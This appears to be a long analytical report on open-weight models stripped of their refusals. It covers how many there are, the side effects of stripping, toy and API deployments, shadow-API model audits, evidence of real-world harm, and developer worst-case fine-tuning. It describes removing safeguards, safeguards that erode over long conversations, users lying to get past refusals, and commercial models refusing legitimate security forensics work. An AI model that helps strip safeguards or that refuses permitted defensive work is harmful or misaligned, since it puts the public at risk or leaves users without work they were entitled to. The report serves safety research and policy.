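Published counts of uncensored models range from about 600 to more than 29,000 and do not rise steadily with time, and the sources counted different sets of models. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the US broadcaster NPR published by WXXI News, compared the number of models listed as "abliterated" on Hugging Face with the number two years earlier. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) used the relations between models, such as which one a modifier had fine-tuned or merged to make another, to find uncensored models that may not be labelled as such. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, in The Irish Times, includes a count of the models made with one removal tool, which the tool's developer gave to the Financial Times.

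| Date | Number | What the number covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 600 | Models listed as "abliterated" | WXXI News |
| August 2025 | Over 11,000 | Uncensored models, identified from their relations to other models and data | *Consiglieres in the Shadow* |
| October 2025 | 8,608 | Repositories whose names, tags or descriptions suggest weaker safeguards | *Uncensored AI in the Wild* |
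| May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Models listed as "abliterated" | WXXI News |
| 2026 | Over 3,500 | Models made with one removal tool, according to its developer | The Irish Times |
| Late September 2026 | Over 29,000 | Repositories advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards | CBS News |

Only the two WXXI News figures use the same label at different dates, and they show a tenfold increase in about two years. Part of that increase may come from modifiers switching from older methods to a newer one, since "abliterated" covers only one way of removing refusals. Because the label is so narrow, a count in May 2026 could also be lower than one from the previous October.

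A repository is a page of files on the hub, and several repositories can hold versions of the same model. One modifier can publish a stripped model at full size, and others can then post compressed versions of it on their own pages. The number of repositories therefore gives a fair idea of how easy these models are to find, but it overstates how many different models people have stripped.

Relying on self-description causes both undercounts and overcounts. A keyword search misses models whose modifiers don't use the expected words, which may be one reason *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found more models than the keyword search did two months later. The keywords in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* also included "roleplay", which many people would use for a harmless storytelling model, and the study kept ambiguous cases. It tested 20 models out of the 8,608 repositories. Nobody has published a count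 limited to models that testing has shown to lack refusals, so the figure of 29,000 is best read as a count of models advertised as lacking them.

### Downloads and speed

The removal tool's developer also told the Financial Times that people had downloaded models made with it 13 million times. That is an average of about 3,700 downloads for each of the 3,500 models, but downloads are distributed very unevenly. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found that the top 5% of providers accounted for over 60% of downloads. To reduce downloads, a hub could therefore start with a few accounts, although others could upload the same files again.

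Download totals are a poor measure of how many people use a model. Hugging Face does not publish how many different people are behind a total, and someone who runs a model on rented servers may add to it each time they start a new machine. Totals can also miss users, because the hub hides or does not track downloads for some repositories and cannot count copies that people pass to each other. Use through an inference provider would also go uncounted. That omission was probably small in October 2025, when *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies.

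More than half of the repositories in that study packaged their models for consumer hardware, but the full-precision and 16-bit versions were downloaded most. These versions need more memory, so some of the demand may come from people with better equipment than an ordinary laptop, or from modifiers who want a good copy to work on, though the download totals don't separate the two groups.

The average delay between a model's release and the first stripped copy has fallen from more than 24 days in 2024 to less than three days now, according to ENTER.CO, which cites the October research. Over the summer of 2026, the group found builds advertised as stripped versions of a new Alibaba model within a day of its release. It ran one on a laptop and confirmed that the model answered the most serious kind of request. The tool developer says he removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90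 minutes.

These averages cover only models whose safeguards somebody did remove, and copies advertised as stripped do not always work. But when altered copies appear within days of a release, a government has too little time to test the model, publish the result and have anyone act on it first. In 2024, evaluators who waited for the release would have had several weeks. Now they would have to do the work before release, on a version of the model that resembles what modifiers will make.

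Such a version would also have to resemble a strong model. According to the October research, some stripped models available for download are only months behind the frontier. Most people don't have the hardware to run a stripped copy of a very large model at home, but they could rent computers to do it.

### What else does removal change?

A model whose safeguards have been removed usually keeps most of its original ability. Removing them can make it worse at ordinary work, however, and this risk seems greater with the largest models. Even a model that keeps its ability may not behave the same way on harmless tasks.

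Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested this with stock picking. The four models tested were Google's Gemma 4 (26 billion parameters), Alibaba's Qwen3 (30 billion), and a stripped copy of each. Each model played a fund's research director and used identical briefings to decide whether each of 60 companies on the Warsaw exchange would rise or fall, for each of 18 weeks. Each made every decision five times, for a total of 21,600 decisions across the four models. The originals never refused the task, so any difference between an original and its copy had to be a side effect of the stripping.

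The stripped copies were more optimistic than the originals. The stripped Gemma model bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than its original (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 16.0), and the stripped Qwen model did so 7.4 points more often (5.0 to 9.7). The added optimism did not make them better at predicting the market. The Warsaw market rose 15.4% over the period, and the stripped Gemma model did better than its original in weeks when the market rose and worse in weeks when it fell.

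Other changes depended on the model. On a scale from 0 to 1, stated confidence rose by 0.109 in Qwen's stripped copy and fell by 0.008 in Gemma's. The original Qwen model chose the shortest time horizon for about 95% of its bets, and its stripped copy did so for about 55%. Both copies used fewer words of doubt when asked to criticise their own decisions, even though Gemma's stated confidence had fallen slightly. Either copy could mislead someone who judges how sure an agent is by reading its explanations.

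Loss of ability does not seem to explain these shifts. All four models formatted every answer correctly. The stripped Gemma model gave a specific price or level that would change its answer 85% of the time, against 95% for the original, but the stripped Qwen model followed the instructions as well as its original did. This fits the usual pattern, in which capability results still hold after a model's refusals are removed. However, those results would be a poor guide to how a stripped model weighs risks when it works as an agent.

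The optimism finding deserves the most weight because Fafuła had committed to testing it before collecting the data. The data did not support a second prediction, about low confidence. Fafuła treats a third, about words of doubt, as exploratory because the word list was not ready in time. One publisher made both stripped copies, so copies made by others might have different side effects. A nearly unpredictable stock market is also an unusual place to look for side effects, and two models are too few to say how common the optimism is.

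Some apparent side effects came from the files and software around the weights. The publisher of the stripped Gemma model had included an outdated file for formatting prompts, which garbled the instructions without producing any error. Fafuła threw out the run and repeated it with the original model's file. In an earlier pilot, the original and stripped models had been compressed with different software, and the clean experiment overturned the pilot's main finding. A business that downloads a stripped model is unlikely to make such checks, so it may be unable to tell whether a bad decision came from the altered weights, the compression or the prompt formatting.

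## What changes when a third party puts a model into an app, a hosting service or an agent?

An app maker, inference provider or agent builder can change how a model behaves without changing its weights. How much the original developer can do about it depends largely on whether requests still reach the developer's servers.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a five-year-old asks a talking toy where the matches are. The toy is little more than a microphone, a speaker and an internet connection, and the model runs on a remote server.

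First, software turns the child's speech into text, and it can make errors before the model receives anything. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot called Miko 3 that sometimes misheard "Hey Miko" as "CS GO", the abbreviation for a shooting game meant for players aged 17 and over. When a researcher asked it to dance, it described a taunting move from the game. It made the same mistake in the setting for five-year-olds.

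Next, the app maker's server puts together the message for the model. The child's question is usually a small part of it. The server adds standing instructions (for example, that the model is a friendly bear talking to a small child), the earlier conversation, and perhaps the child's name or age from a profile. It may also check the question against a list of forbidden topics and return a stock answer without using the model.

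The server then sends the message to the original developer through an API, which lets one company's software use another's model. The developer can run its own filters on the message before or after the model replies. It sees the instructions, as much of the conversation as the app maker passes on, and the account that pays for the request. It does not hear the child's voice, and it learns the child's age only if the app maker includes it. The app maker can also send the message without mentioning that the product is a toy.

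Finally, the reply goes back to the app maker's server, which can block or rewrite it before the toy speaks. Only the app maker can know what the child heard. If the app maker sends some questions to a second company's model, it is also the only company that can see the whole conversation.

An evaluator who tests the model alone covers only the developer's part of this route, usually with instructions the evaluator wrote. Someone who buys the toy and talks to it tests the whole route, but often cannot tell which part went wrong.

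### The toy bear Kumma

The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, bought four AI toys for the 2025 edition of its annual toy safety report. One could not stay online long enough for a full test. The other three were Miko 3; Grok, a stuffed rocket from Curio that is unrelated to xAI's model; and Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy. Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, and its owner could choose other models on a web page.

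Murray and colleagues asked the toys about dangerous household objects and about sex, drugs and violence. When running on GPT-4o, Kumma suggested places to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, though it sometimes also advised the user to ask an adult. It gave its most detailed answer about matches, with steps for lighting one, after the researchers had switched it to Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral. Some press coverage mixed up the results from the two models. For example, Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* attributes the advice about knives and pills to the Mistral version. The difference matters because OpenAI can filter only the answers that its own models write.

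In short exchanges about mature topics, Kumma tended to give a little information and then change the subject. It did much worse in conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour. When a researcher mentioned "kink", the toy, still running on GPT-4o, explained it and asked about the user's own preferences. In other conversations it described sexual practices in detail and, unprompted, introduced role play between teachers and students.

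PIRG accepts that a child is unlikely to ask such questions in the same way. The testers were adults, one of them pressed the subject persistently, and the toys gave different answers to the same question at different times. The results show what Kumma could produce but don't measure how often a child would hear it. But the bear itself supplied much of the worst material, so a child would not have had to think of it.

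The length of the conversations is probably the most useful detail for evaluators. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken as a conversation goes on. A benchmark that tests a model with single questions, as Tech Against Terrorism's pilot did, would miss this kind of failure, and so would a toy maker who tried only a few awkward questions.

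The other two toys did better. Curio's rocket refused most of the questions about dangerous objects and kept to its limits in long conversations too. Miko 3 seemed to retain almost nothing from one question to the next, which made it less engaging but also made its conversations unlikely to drift. PIRG believes that at least three of the four toys relied partly on some version of ChatGPT. If so, the toy makers' own choices probably explain much of the difference. But neither Curio nor Miko makes clear which model its toy uses, so differences between models may also play a part.

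### What can the original developer still do?

OpenAI could act without FoloToy's cooperation. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (Harding, 2025) reports that OpenAI suspended the company a day after PIRG published its findings. *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (Veltman, 2025) reports that OpenAI said its rules on protecting minors apply to every developer using its API, and that it monitors and enforces them. OpenAI also gives app makers tools for detecting harmful content, but PIRG could not establish whether app makers have to use them.

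The original developer could not have done the same to a toy maker that ran a downloaded model on its own computers. Because developers of closed models can filter, monitor and cut off the apps built on them, the gap between official testing and actual use is narrower for those apps than for downloaded weights.

OpenAI has described its monitoring in general terms, but the suspension followed a consumer group's report, and nothing in OpenAI's public response suggests that its own systems had caught the conversations earlier. Model companies also know little about the products at the start. In a test reported in Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, PIRG signed up as a developer with five companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether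 it was for minors. PIRG then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, each time in less than 15 minutes.

These companies are stricter with their own chatbots. OpenAI, Meta and xAI do not allow children under 13 to use theirs, and Anthropic requires users to be at least 18. Google forbids developers to use its models in products for minors, yet PIRG found at least five toys on sale that were said to use Gemini. These claims may be false, but Google would have to investigate the toys to find out.

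Sources conflict on which model Kumma used after the suspension. FoloToy stopped selling the bear, spent about a week on a safety review, and put it back on sale in November 2025. The web page for choosing a model then offered two versions of GPT-5.1. Landymore inferred that OpenAI had restored access, but neither company confirmed it. AFP, citing FoloToy's website, reported that the bear now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. In March 2026 OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked, while FoloToy still advertised GPT-5.1. FoloToy may have made a false claim or regained access through an account in another name.

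Under any of these explanations, the suspension did not keep the bear off the market. FoloToy says in *Building AI Toys for Families* that its toys do not by default rely on a single language model provider. An app maker with that design can replace a lost supplier with another whose filters and rules may be quite different.

Harding reports that in PIRG's retest in December 2025, Kumma no longer explained how to light matches or what kinks are. ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk* reports that PIRG found improvements again in its 2026 tests. FoloToy credits tighter rules in the part of its own system that sits between the toy and the model. Landymore suspects that most of the improvement came from replacing GPT-4o. FoloToy apparently made both changes within a few weeks, under heavy public criticism, so the improvement can't be credited to either one,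 or to OpenAI's suspension.

A more basic limit on the developer's control is that it may not know whether a product uses its model. The Chinese company Alilo advertised its Smart AI Bunny toy as using GPT-4o mini, and PIRG published a video of the toy discussing "kink". OpenAI told Harding that it had no direct relationship with Alilo, had seen no API activity from Alilo's domain and was investigating. Alilo may have bought access through another company, or the advertisement may have been wrong, and until OpenAI knows which, it cannot identify an account to close.

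A year later, the Bunny again gave PIRG's researchers sexually explicit answers. This time, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed online listings for the toys PIRG had flagged, according to KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*. Amazon now requires approval for AI toys sold on its site, and New York and California have passed temporary bans, according to Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand*. Shops can remove a toy without knowing which model is inside it, which gave the retailers an advantage over OpenAI in the Bunny's case.

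### Which model is answering?

Alilo's customers had to rely on the advertisement to know which model they were talking to. App makers can be in the same position if they buy access from a reseller. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) investigates "shadow APIs", resellers whose claims about which model they serve may be false. It first tried to identify the models by "fingerprinting", which compares a service's answers with the characteristic answers of known models. It then ran a second, statistical check on three of the resellers, using competition mathematics, difficult science questions and two collections of harmful requests.

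At one reseller, the outputs sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini differed from those of the official models on both the mathematics and the science questions. The fingerprints also indicated a mismatch. This is good evidence that customers were not getting what the official service provides, but the statistical check does not identify what they got instead. Passing the check would not prove that a reseller is honest either, because it covers only the questions asked. Even an app maker who reads OpenAI's safety tests carefully may therefore be reading about a model that the app does not use.

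The statistical check comes from *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), which developed it for more reputable services. Besides the compression and software errors that NAAIMES warns about, an inference provider may add a hidden watermark to a model's text. Customers would often have no way to know about these changes.

Comparing a few answers side by side is not enough, because language models choose their words partly at random and two faithful copies will rarely give the same answer twice. Gao and colleagues therefore collect several answers to each prompt from the provider, and several more from a reference copy of the weights. They count how many positions in two answers contain the same character, and use this count as a measure of similarity. Call the average similarity between two reference answers A, between two of the provider's answers B, and between one of each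 C. Leaving aside some scaling, the distance between the two sources is

A + B − 2C.

If all three averages (A, B and C) are 20, the distance is 20 + 20 − 40 = 0, and the provider's answers look like the reference answers. If the provider's answers resemble each other more (B = 24) and the reference answers resemble each other less (C = 18), while A is still 20, the distance rises to 24 + 18 − 40 = 2. The auditor then works out how often chance alone would produce a distance that large between two samples from the same model. If it almost never would, the auditor concludes that the provider is serving something different.

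In trials with changes the researchers made themselves, the test detected a median of 77.4% of them with about ten answers per prompt. It could usually detect fine-tuning too, even after a single pass through 1,000 examples. Training a model on computer code detectably changed how it continued passages from Wikipedia. A small modification for one purpose can therefore affect unrelated text, which helps auditors detect it.

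The researchers then tested 31 endpoints from nine commercial providers in the summer of 2024. Each endpoint was one provider's version of one of four Llama models. The researchers asked every endpoint to continue Wikipedia passages in five languages, and also tested those for the two smaller models on writing code and following general instructions. They flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both Meta's full-precision weights and a 16-bit version, to avoid penalising a common and mostly harmless form of compression.

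The tests flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed at least one test, as did three of the four at Amazon Bedrock. Microsoft Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed every test. Liang co-founded Together AI, although the paper states that no provider learned of the research before publication. Only two of the nine providers had disclosed anything that might alter a model's output. One was Together AI, which had disclosed compression.

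Answers from Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama 3 model differed from those of Meta's original about as much as answers from another company's model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did. But different answers can be equally good. On the coding test, the distance between two providers' answers accounted for only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracy scores. Gao and colleagues did not measure safety, so their results don't show how often flagged endpoints refused harmful requests compared with the original model.

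These 2024 results are no longer a sound basis for choosing a host, because the models are old and providers often revise their software. The method is less dated. Each audit cost less than a dollar, so an app maker or a government office could afford frequent checks, and any proposal for duties on hosts can take that price into account. The method requires a trustworthy reference copy of the model. Anyone with enough hardware can make one from published weights, but an auditor of a closed model has to collect the reference answers from the original developer's own service.

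### Memory and tools

An agent also keeps working after the first answer. The scaffold sends the model a goal and a list of tools. The model requests one, for example to open a web page. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to a running record and sends the record back to the model, which requests the next tool. This continues until the model reports that the task is complete or the scaffold stops it. By the twentieth round, most of what the model receives may be web pages, files and its own earlier output, with the app maker's instructions a small part at the top. An evaluation that puts only single questions to the base model does not test it under these conditions.

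PIRG's 2026 toy tests are a modest example of how persistent questioning can weaken safeguards. All seven toys the group tested gave some information about where to find dangerous household objects, according to CBS News' *Maryland group shares annual "Trouble in Toyland" list ahead of holiday shopping*. Two, the Alilo Bunny and the GoLabs AI Panda, began with answers suited to a child but became sexually explicit under extended questioning. The Bunny's safeguards began to weaken after about 20 minutes, and the Panda's after 30 to 40.

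The Panda also had a long-term memory and could pick up a conversation a month later. KERO reports that once the Panda's safeguards had failed, switching it off and on again did not restore them. A young child could therefore continue a conversation that an adult or older sibling had steered somewhere unsuitable. An evaluator who started every test with a new conversation would miss this fault. Miko 3 did not have this problem in 2025 because it remembered so little.

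Unlike a toy that can only talk, an agent may be able to send an email, delete a file or spend money, so the same drift over a long session could end in an action that nobody can undo. The original developer of a closed model can see the text that the scaffold sends in each round, which may include the results of earlier actions. But it can't see whether the scaffold asked a person for approval before acting, unless the scaffold includes that in the text. If an agent builder uses one company's model to plan a task and another's to carry it out, each developer sees only part of the work and may have no reason to suspect a problem with the whole task.

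If each configuration needs its own test, as Gringras concluded, information about an agent's base model is not enough. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) collects information about 30 agents themselves, with separate categories for legal matters, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, interaction with other systems, evaluation, and safety. The index favours depth over breadth and concentrates on the most widely deployed agents, which are likely to affect the most people. A small company's agent, which outsiders are less likely to have tested at all, will usually have no entry.

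## How much harm has come from this use, and how much of it is new?

Models stripped of their safeguards are easy to find and comply with most harmful requests, yet very few public cases link one to a crime or an injury. In March 2025, Williams and colleagues called verifiable examples of harm by people who modify models "surprisingly scarce". They suggested this is because it is hard to prove that a particular modification caused a particular harm, and because journalists focus on the misuse of an AI system without asking which model it ran on or whether anyone had changed it.

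Both reasons suggest that some harm goes unrecorded. But the record would look much the same if people who modify models had caused little harm so far, and the cases that have come to light since 2025 do not show which explanation is better.

Even a proven case of harm may not show that modifying the model made a difference. Someone who gets advice on an attack from a model with its safeguards removed has gained little from their removal if ChatGPT would have given the same answer. If an hour with a search engine would have been enough, they have gained little from using AI at all.

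### Cases involving stripped models

The clearest case is a chatbot that Tech Against Terrorism identified in its October 2026 research. The seller, a self-described National Socialist, charged $14.88, which combines two numbers that neo-Nazis use as code. LBC reports that he removed a model's safeguards himself, while ENTER.CO reports that he trained his chatbot from a model that was already stripped of them. ENTER.CO's version fits better with what Adam Hadley, the group's director, told LBC, which is that the man took a copy without safety controls, gave it a persona and started charging for it. If so, the seller did not need to know how to remove refusals, because someone else had already published a model without them.

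LBC reports that this chatbot also answered questions about explosives and biological toxins and wrote a tribute to a named terrorist. CBS News attributes the same three answers to a stripped Alibaba model that the researchers ran on a laptop. LBC may have merged two findings, or the seller may have built on that model. None of these outlets says how many people paid for the chatbot or links it to an attack. The case shows that an extremist has turned a stripped model into a commercial product, but not what the customers did with it.

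Tech Against Terrorism says that it found no other evidence of terrorists using the models. It is probably referring to models with their safeguards removed, since it keeps a list of plots in which people used ordinary commercial chatbots.

An NPR report published by WXXI News collects several smaller pieces of evidence. The Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit, said a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on Trump Tower. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted AI to make scam calls asked how to get around a model's safeguards, and another user recommended a tool for removing them. Several people on X said they had made pornography with models whose safeguards had been removed. The chat-room member may have been boasting, and the forum exchange shows that a user intended to commit fraud but not that anyone was defrauded. The pornography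 may have harmed nobody, or it may have depicted real people without their consent.

Much of the other evidence comes from demonstrations. In April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives watched researchers from NCITE, a counterterrorism consortium supported by the Department of Homeland Security, test stripped models. One congressman called the demonstration frightening and said people could use such software to build weapons of mass destruction. Such a demonstration can show what a model will write, but not whether a reader could build anything from it. The US PIRG Education Fund's tests of talking toys have a similar limit, since they recorded what the toys said to adult testers and did not document an injury to a child.

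### Sexual deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes undoubtedly cause harm, but it is unclear how many of them were made with modified models. Fine-tuning an image model on photographs of one person makes it depict that person much more reliably. Williams and colleagues report that modified versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image model, have helped people create more realistic deepfakes. They also cite a 2024 Channel 4 report that hundreds of British celebrities had appeared in deepfake pornography. They do not know whether the makers of those images used modified models, but they think it plausible that at least some did.

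A sexual deepfake harms its subject directly, but investigators can't attribute that harm to whoever modified the model unless they know which model produced the image. Pictures circulating on social media rarely come with that information. In terrorism cases, investigators can often name the chatbot a suspect used, but it is much harder to establish that the chatbot contributed to the attack.

Sexual deepfakes are better compared with images made in other ways, including with ordinary editing software and commercial AI products, than with what a search engine can find, because a sexual image of a particular schoolteacher does not exist until somebody makes it. NPR notes that people have used popular chatbots with their safeguards in place to generate deepfake images of child sexual abuse. Modified models are therefore not the only source, and nobody can say what share of the harm comes from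 them without knowing which tools people used. Still, sexual deepfakes are probably the strongest candidate for serious harm from modified models, because someone can modify a model specifically to make sexual images of one person.

### What the incident tracker can show

By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism's tracker contained more than 30 public cases in which AI had served as an "operational assistant" in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. ENTER.CO repeated these totals in October.

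These totals count commercial chatbots and modified models together, so we can't tell from them how many cases involved modified models or third-party applications. A plot in which someone used ChatGPT through OpenAI's own website isn't evidence about either, because the user had OpenAI's product with its safeguards in place. The tools named in public accounts are usually developers' own products like this one.

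The best-known example is the car bomb that exploded near the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025, killing at least a dozen people and injuring more than 20. The group's pilot report, quoted in The National, says the plotters' "in-house engineer" used ChatGPT and YouTube to research explosive chemistry and how to build devices. India's National Investigation Agency also says the accused used ChatGPT, according to the OECD's *AI Misused for Terror Engineering in Delhi Red Fort Blast* (2026). That entry, which carries an AI-generated summary, treats the misuse as a direct contribution to the bombing, but its evidence doesn't establish this. The evidence concerns instructions for rockets and explosive mixtures, whereas the attackers used a car bomb, and the engineer might have learned what he needed from YouTube alone.

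Three other cases follow the same pattern, though the tracker may not include them. A 17-year-old in the Sarthe region of France used ChatGPT to research explosives for planned attacks (OECD, *French Teen Used ChatGPT to Plan Terrorist Attacks*, 2025). French investigators allege that a man planning an attack in Paris used it for similar research (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1625*). Police stopped both plots before an attack. In Tira, Israel, a 16-year-old allegedly consulted ChatGPT before trying to stab an officer at a police station (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1490*).

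Organised groups seem to use commercial products too. In Cambridge University research reported by the German broadcaster DW, members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram described using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to plan attacks, design explosive devices and repair weapons. Staff at Moonshot, which works against online threats and is unrelated to the Chinese AI company, told DW that extremists were sharing the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. Extremists who pay for a product presumably find it worth the money despite its safeguards. They may also get past some refusals by lying about their purpose, as Tech Against Terrorism's researchers did.

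However, known cases probably overstate the share of commercial chatbots, because OpenAI can see its customers' requests but nobody sees requests to a model run at home. Suppose 100 plotters use AI, 80 through a commercial chatbot and 20 through a stripped model at home. If investigators discover the AI use of half the chatbot users but only a tenth of the home users, the public record will contain 40 chatbot cases and two stripped-model cases. Stripped models would then make up 20% of actual use but less than 5% of known cases. The real detection rates are unknown, and police who seize a laptop may find a downloaded model on it. The record also lags behind events, because a case often becomes public only when somebody is arrested or tried.

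The ChatGPT cases do support another of Tech Against Terrorism's criticisms, that governments reviewing new models concentrate on cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks and treat terrorism as secondary. Governments could correct that by testing the original products for a wider range of misuse, without having to test any modified copies.

### Could a search engine have done the same?

Several experts doubt that chatbots give terrorists much they could not already get. According to *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?*, a DW article reprinted by the Inquirer, a would-be terrorist can fairly easily find material on bomb-making or 3D-printed guns elsewhere on the internet. In the article, a research manager at Moonshot asks whether AI provides information a person could not otherwise get, and whether that makes a real difference.

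Tech Against Terrorism built its July pilot partly to answer this objection. For each request, the group had an AI agent run equivalent web searches to gather what a competent person could find in a comparable time, then graded how far the model's answer went beyond that material. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) subjects, graders also had to consider accuracy, because a wrong answer doesn't help the user even if it sounds confident. The finding that around a third of responses gave usable help is based on this comparison. Of the 27 models, 15 gave at least one answer about CBRN weapons or explosives that exceeded the public baseline, and nine gave answers that the group judged both accurate and detailed enough to act on.

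This is a better reply than pointing out that models answer dangerous questions, but the time limit matters. If a model produces in a minute what a determined person would take a week to find, the week saved would count as help beyond search in the pilot. That saving matters more for an impulsive attacker, who might give up during the week, than for an organised group with an engineer, which probably would not.

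UK AISI's virology experiment addresses the objection more directly because it compared people rather than texts. People with frontier models had higher odds of writing a feasible protocol than people with only the internet. But the experiment covered only one task, and writing a protocol falls far short of producing a virus. Neither study isolates the effect of modification. Only two of the pilot's 27 models were stripped, so most of its evidence concerns what intact models add to a web search. To find out what stripping adds, researchers would have to compare similar people doing the same task with an intact model, a stripped copy or a search engine.

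Unlike a list of search results, a chatbot can also encourage its user. Samuel Hunter, the director of academic research at NCITE, told NPR that some models stripped of their safeguards respond to a bomb plan with cheerful enthusiasm, and he worries about the effect on someone with no other social contact. This concern predates ChatGPT. Police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail at Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, after he had discussed his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth with a chatbot "girlfriend". We can't tell from his case whether he would have gone there without the chatbot. If encouragement is the main danger, counting the dangerous facts in a model's answers will miss much of it.

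### Efficiency or transformation

Some terrorism scholars argue that generative AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do. Terrorists have long preferred tools that are cheap, reliable and close at hand. In the 1970s, the Provisional IRA built bombs with a small mechanical timer sold to remind motorists when their parking would expire. People could already study a target from a laptop before chatbots existed, and making and deploying a chemical or biological weapon still takes skills that people can't get from written instructions. AI makes propaganda easier to produce, but it does so for everyone, and the extra material competes for the same limited attention. These scholars also argue that focusing on hypothetical catastrophes takes time away from the methods terrorists actually use.

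Others reach similar conclusions. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that terrorists will rely overwhelmingly on commercial models, open-source tools and other widely available platforms, with results that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Broekaret and Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute, find that AI makes the worst scenarios more severe but only moderately worsens the more likely ones, such as propaganda and operational planning. They add that small efficiency gains can compound into large effects over time.

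The preference for cheap and available tools can also weaken the sceptics' case. As Tech Against Terrorism points out, a terrorist group can take an existing open model, remove its safeguards and run it offline, where nobody can monitor it. A small modified model is free and needs no account that a company could close, but it may get many answers wrong. The most capable modified models need hardware that few people have at home. A plotter therefore has to choose between convenience and quality, and may still prefer a commercial chatbot, despite its refusals and the records the company keeps.

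So far, the public record fits the efficiency view better. Known attackers used AI alongside ordinary sources, for familiar kinds of violence. But that record mostly reflects older models, and a lack of attacks with them is weak evidence about what people could do with much stronger ones. Open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed models, according to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which NPR cites. Security researchers told NPR that this delay may help defenders, because companies can use the best closed models to find and fix software flaws before attackers with open models exploit them. Companies have this advantage only while the gap lasts, and they must make the repairs to benefit from it.

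### The benefits of free modification

The freedom to modify models also has benefits. Williams and colleagues point out that original developers lack the capacity and specialist knowledge to adapt their models to every field, so other people do much of that work. Some modifiers improve safety by finding faults in a model or, in the case of a security firm, by making it better at defending against attacks. Most of these benefits come from ordinary fine-tuning and would remain even if nobody removed models' refusals.

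The case for removing refusals is narrower. Noam Schwartz, whose company Alice tests AI models for security, told NPR that models without safeguards can help catch criminals and advance cybersecurity research. Hunter suggested that police could use a modified model to simulate terrorist attacks. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a popular removal tool, objects on political grounds that a very small number of companies decide what is acceptable. He fears that power will become entrenched if only the powerful have unrestricted models. His argument does not depend on whether harm is rare, so better statistics would not refute it. It is less convincing as a defence of publishing every modified model, since a public body could give researchers and police access without releasing the models to everyone.

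The best-documented benefit comes from Hugging Face's investigation of the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. To reconstruct the attack, the company had to give a model large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked these requests. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they refused much of the work.

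Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. SC Media reports that the investigation covered more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. Hugging Face says it did in hours what would usually take days. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face had begun reconstructing the attack with open-source models before the two companies' teams made contact. Running the model in-house also kept stolen credentials and other sensitive data from leaving Hugging Face's systems.

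Hugging Face has an interest in the outcome, because its business depends on people sharing models. Its investigation also does not seem to have needed a model with its refusals removed. Hugging Face identified GLM-5.2 by the name of Z.ai's own repository, which suggests that it used the developer's release with its trained refusals intact. The absence of a provider's filters may have helped, or the model may have been less likely to refuse this kind of work. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own computers before an attack, which they could do without altering any weights.

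## Can evaluators test in advance for later modifications?

Before a model is released, evaluators can modify a copy themselves and test it, but they can't test the copies others will make later. A developer can train its own model to be as dangerous as possible and measure the result. Anyone with the weights can also try to remove the model's refusals and record how hard it was. Governments have mostly taken the simpler approach of testing open-weight models as developers supply them, which leaves readers to judge what later modifications might add.

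### Hostile training by the developer

Before OpenAI published the weights of its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers took the role of an attacker. Earlier open-weight releases had come with refusal rates for unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that these rates apply only to the released version, which a determined attacker may alter.

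The researchers worked on the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI also tracks whether its models could speed up AI research, but the researchers left that out because gpt-oss was not close to the level of concern. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, strong training infrastructure, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not have built a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Few of the people who publish models with their safeguards removed have such resources.

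The researchers first trained a version whose refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, while it kept its scores on general benchmarks. They then used reinforcement learning to make one version better at biology problems, with a web browser to look things up, and another better at hacking. The hacking version practised on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player exploits a weakness in a prepared system to find hidden text.

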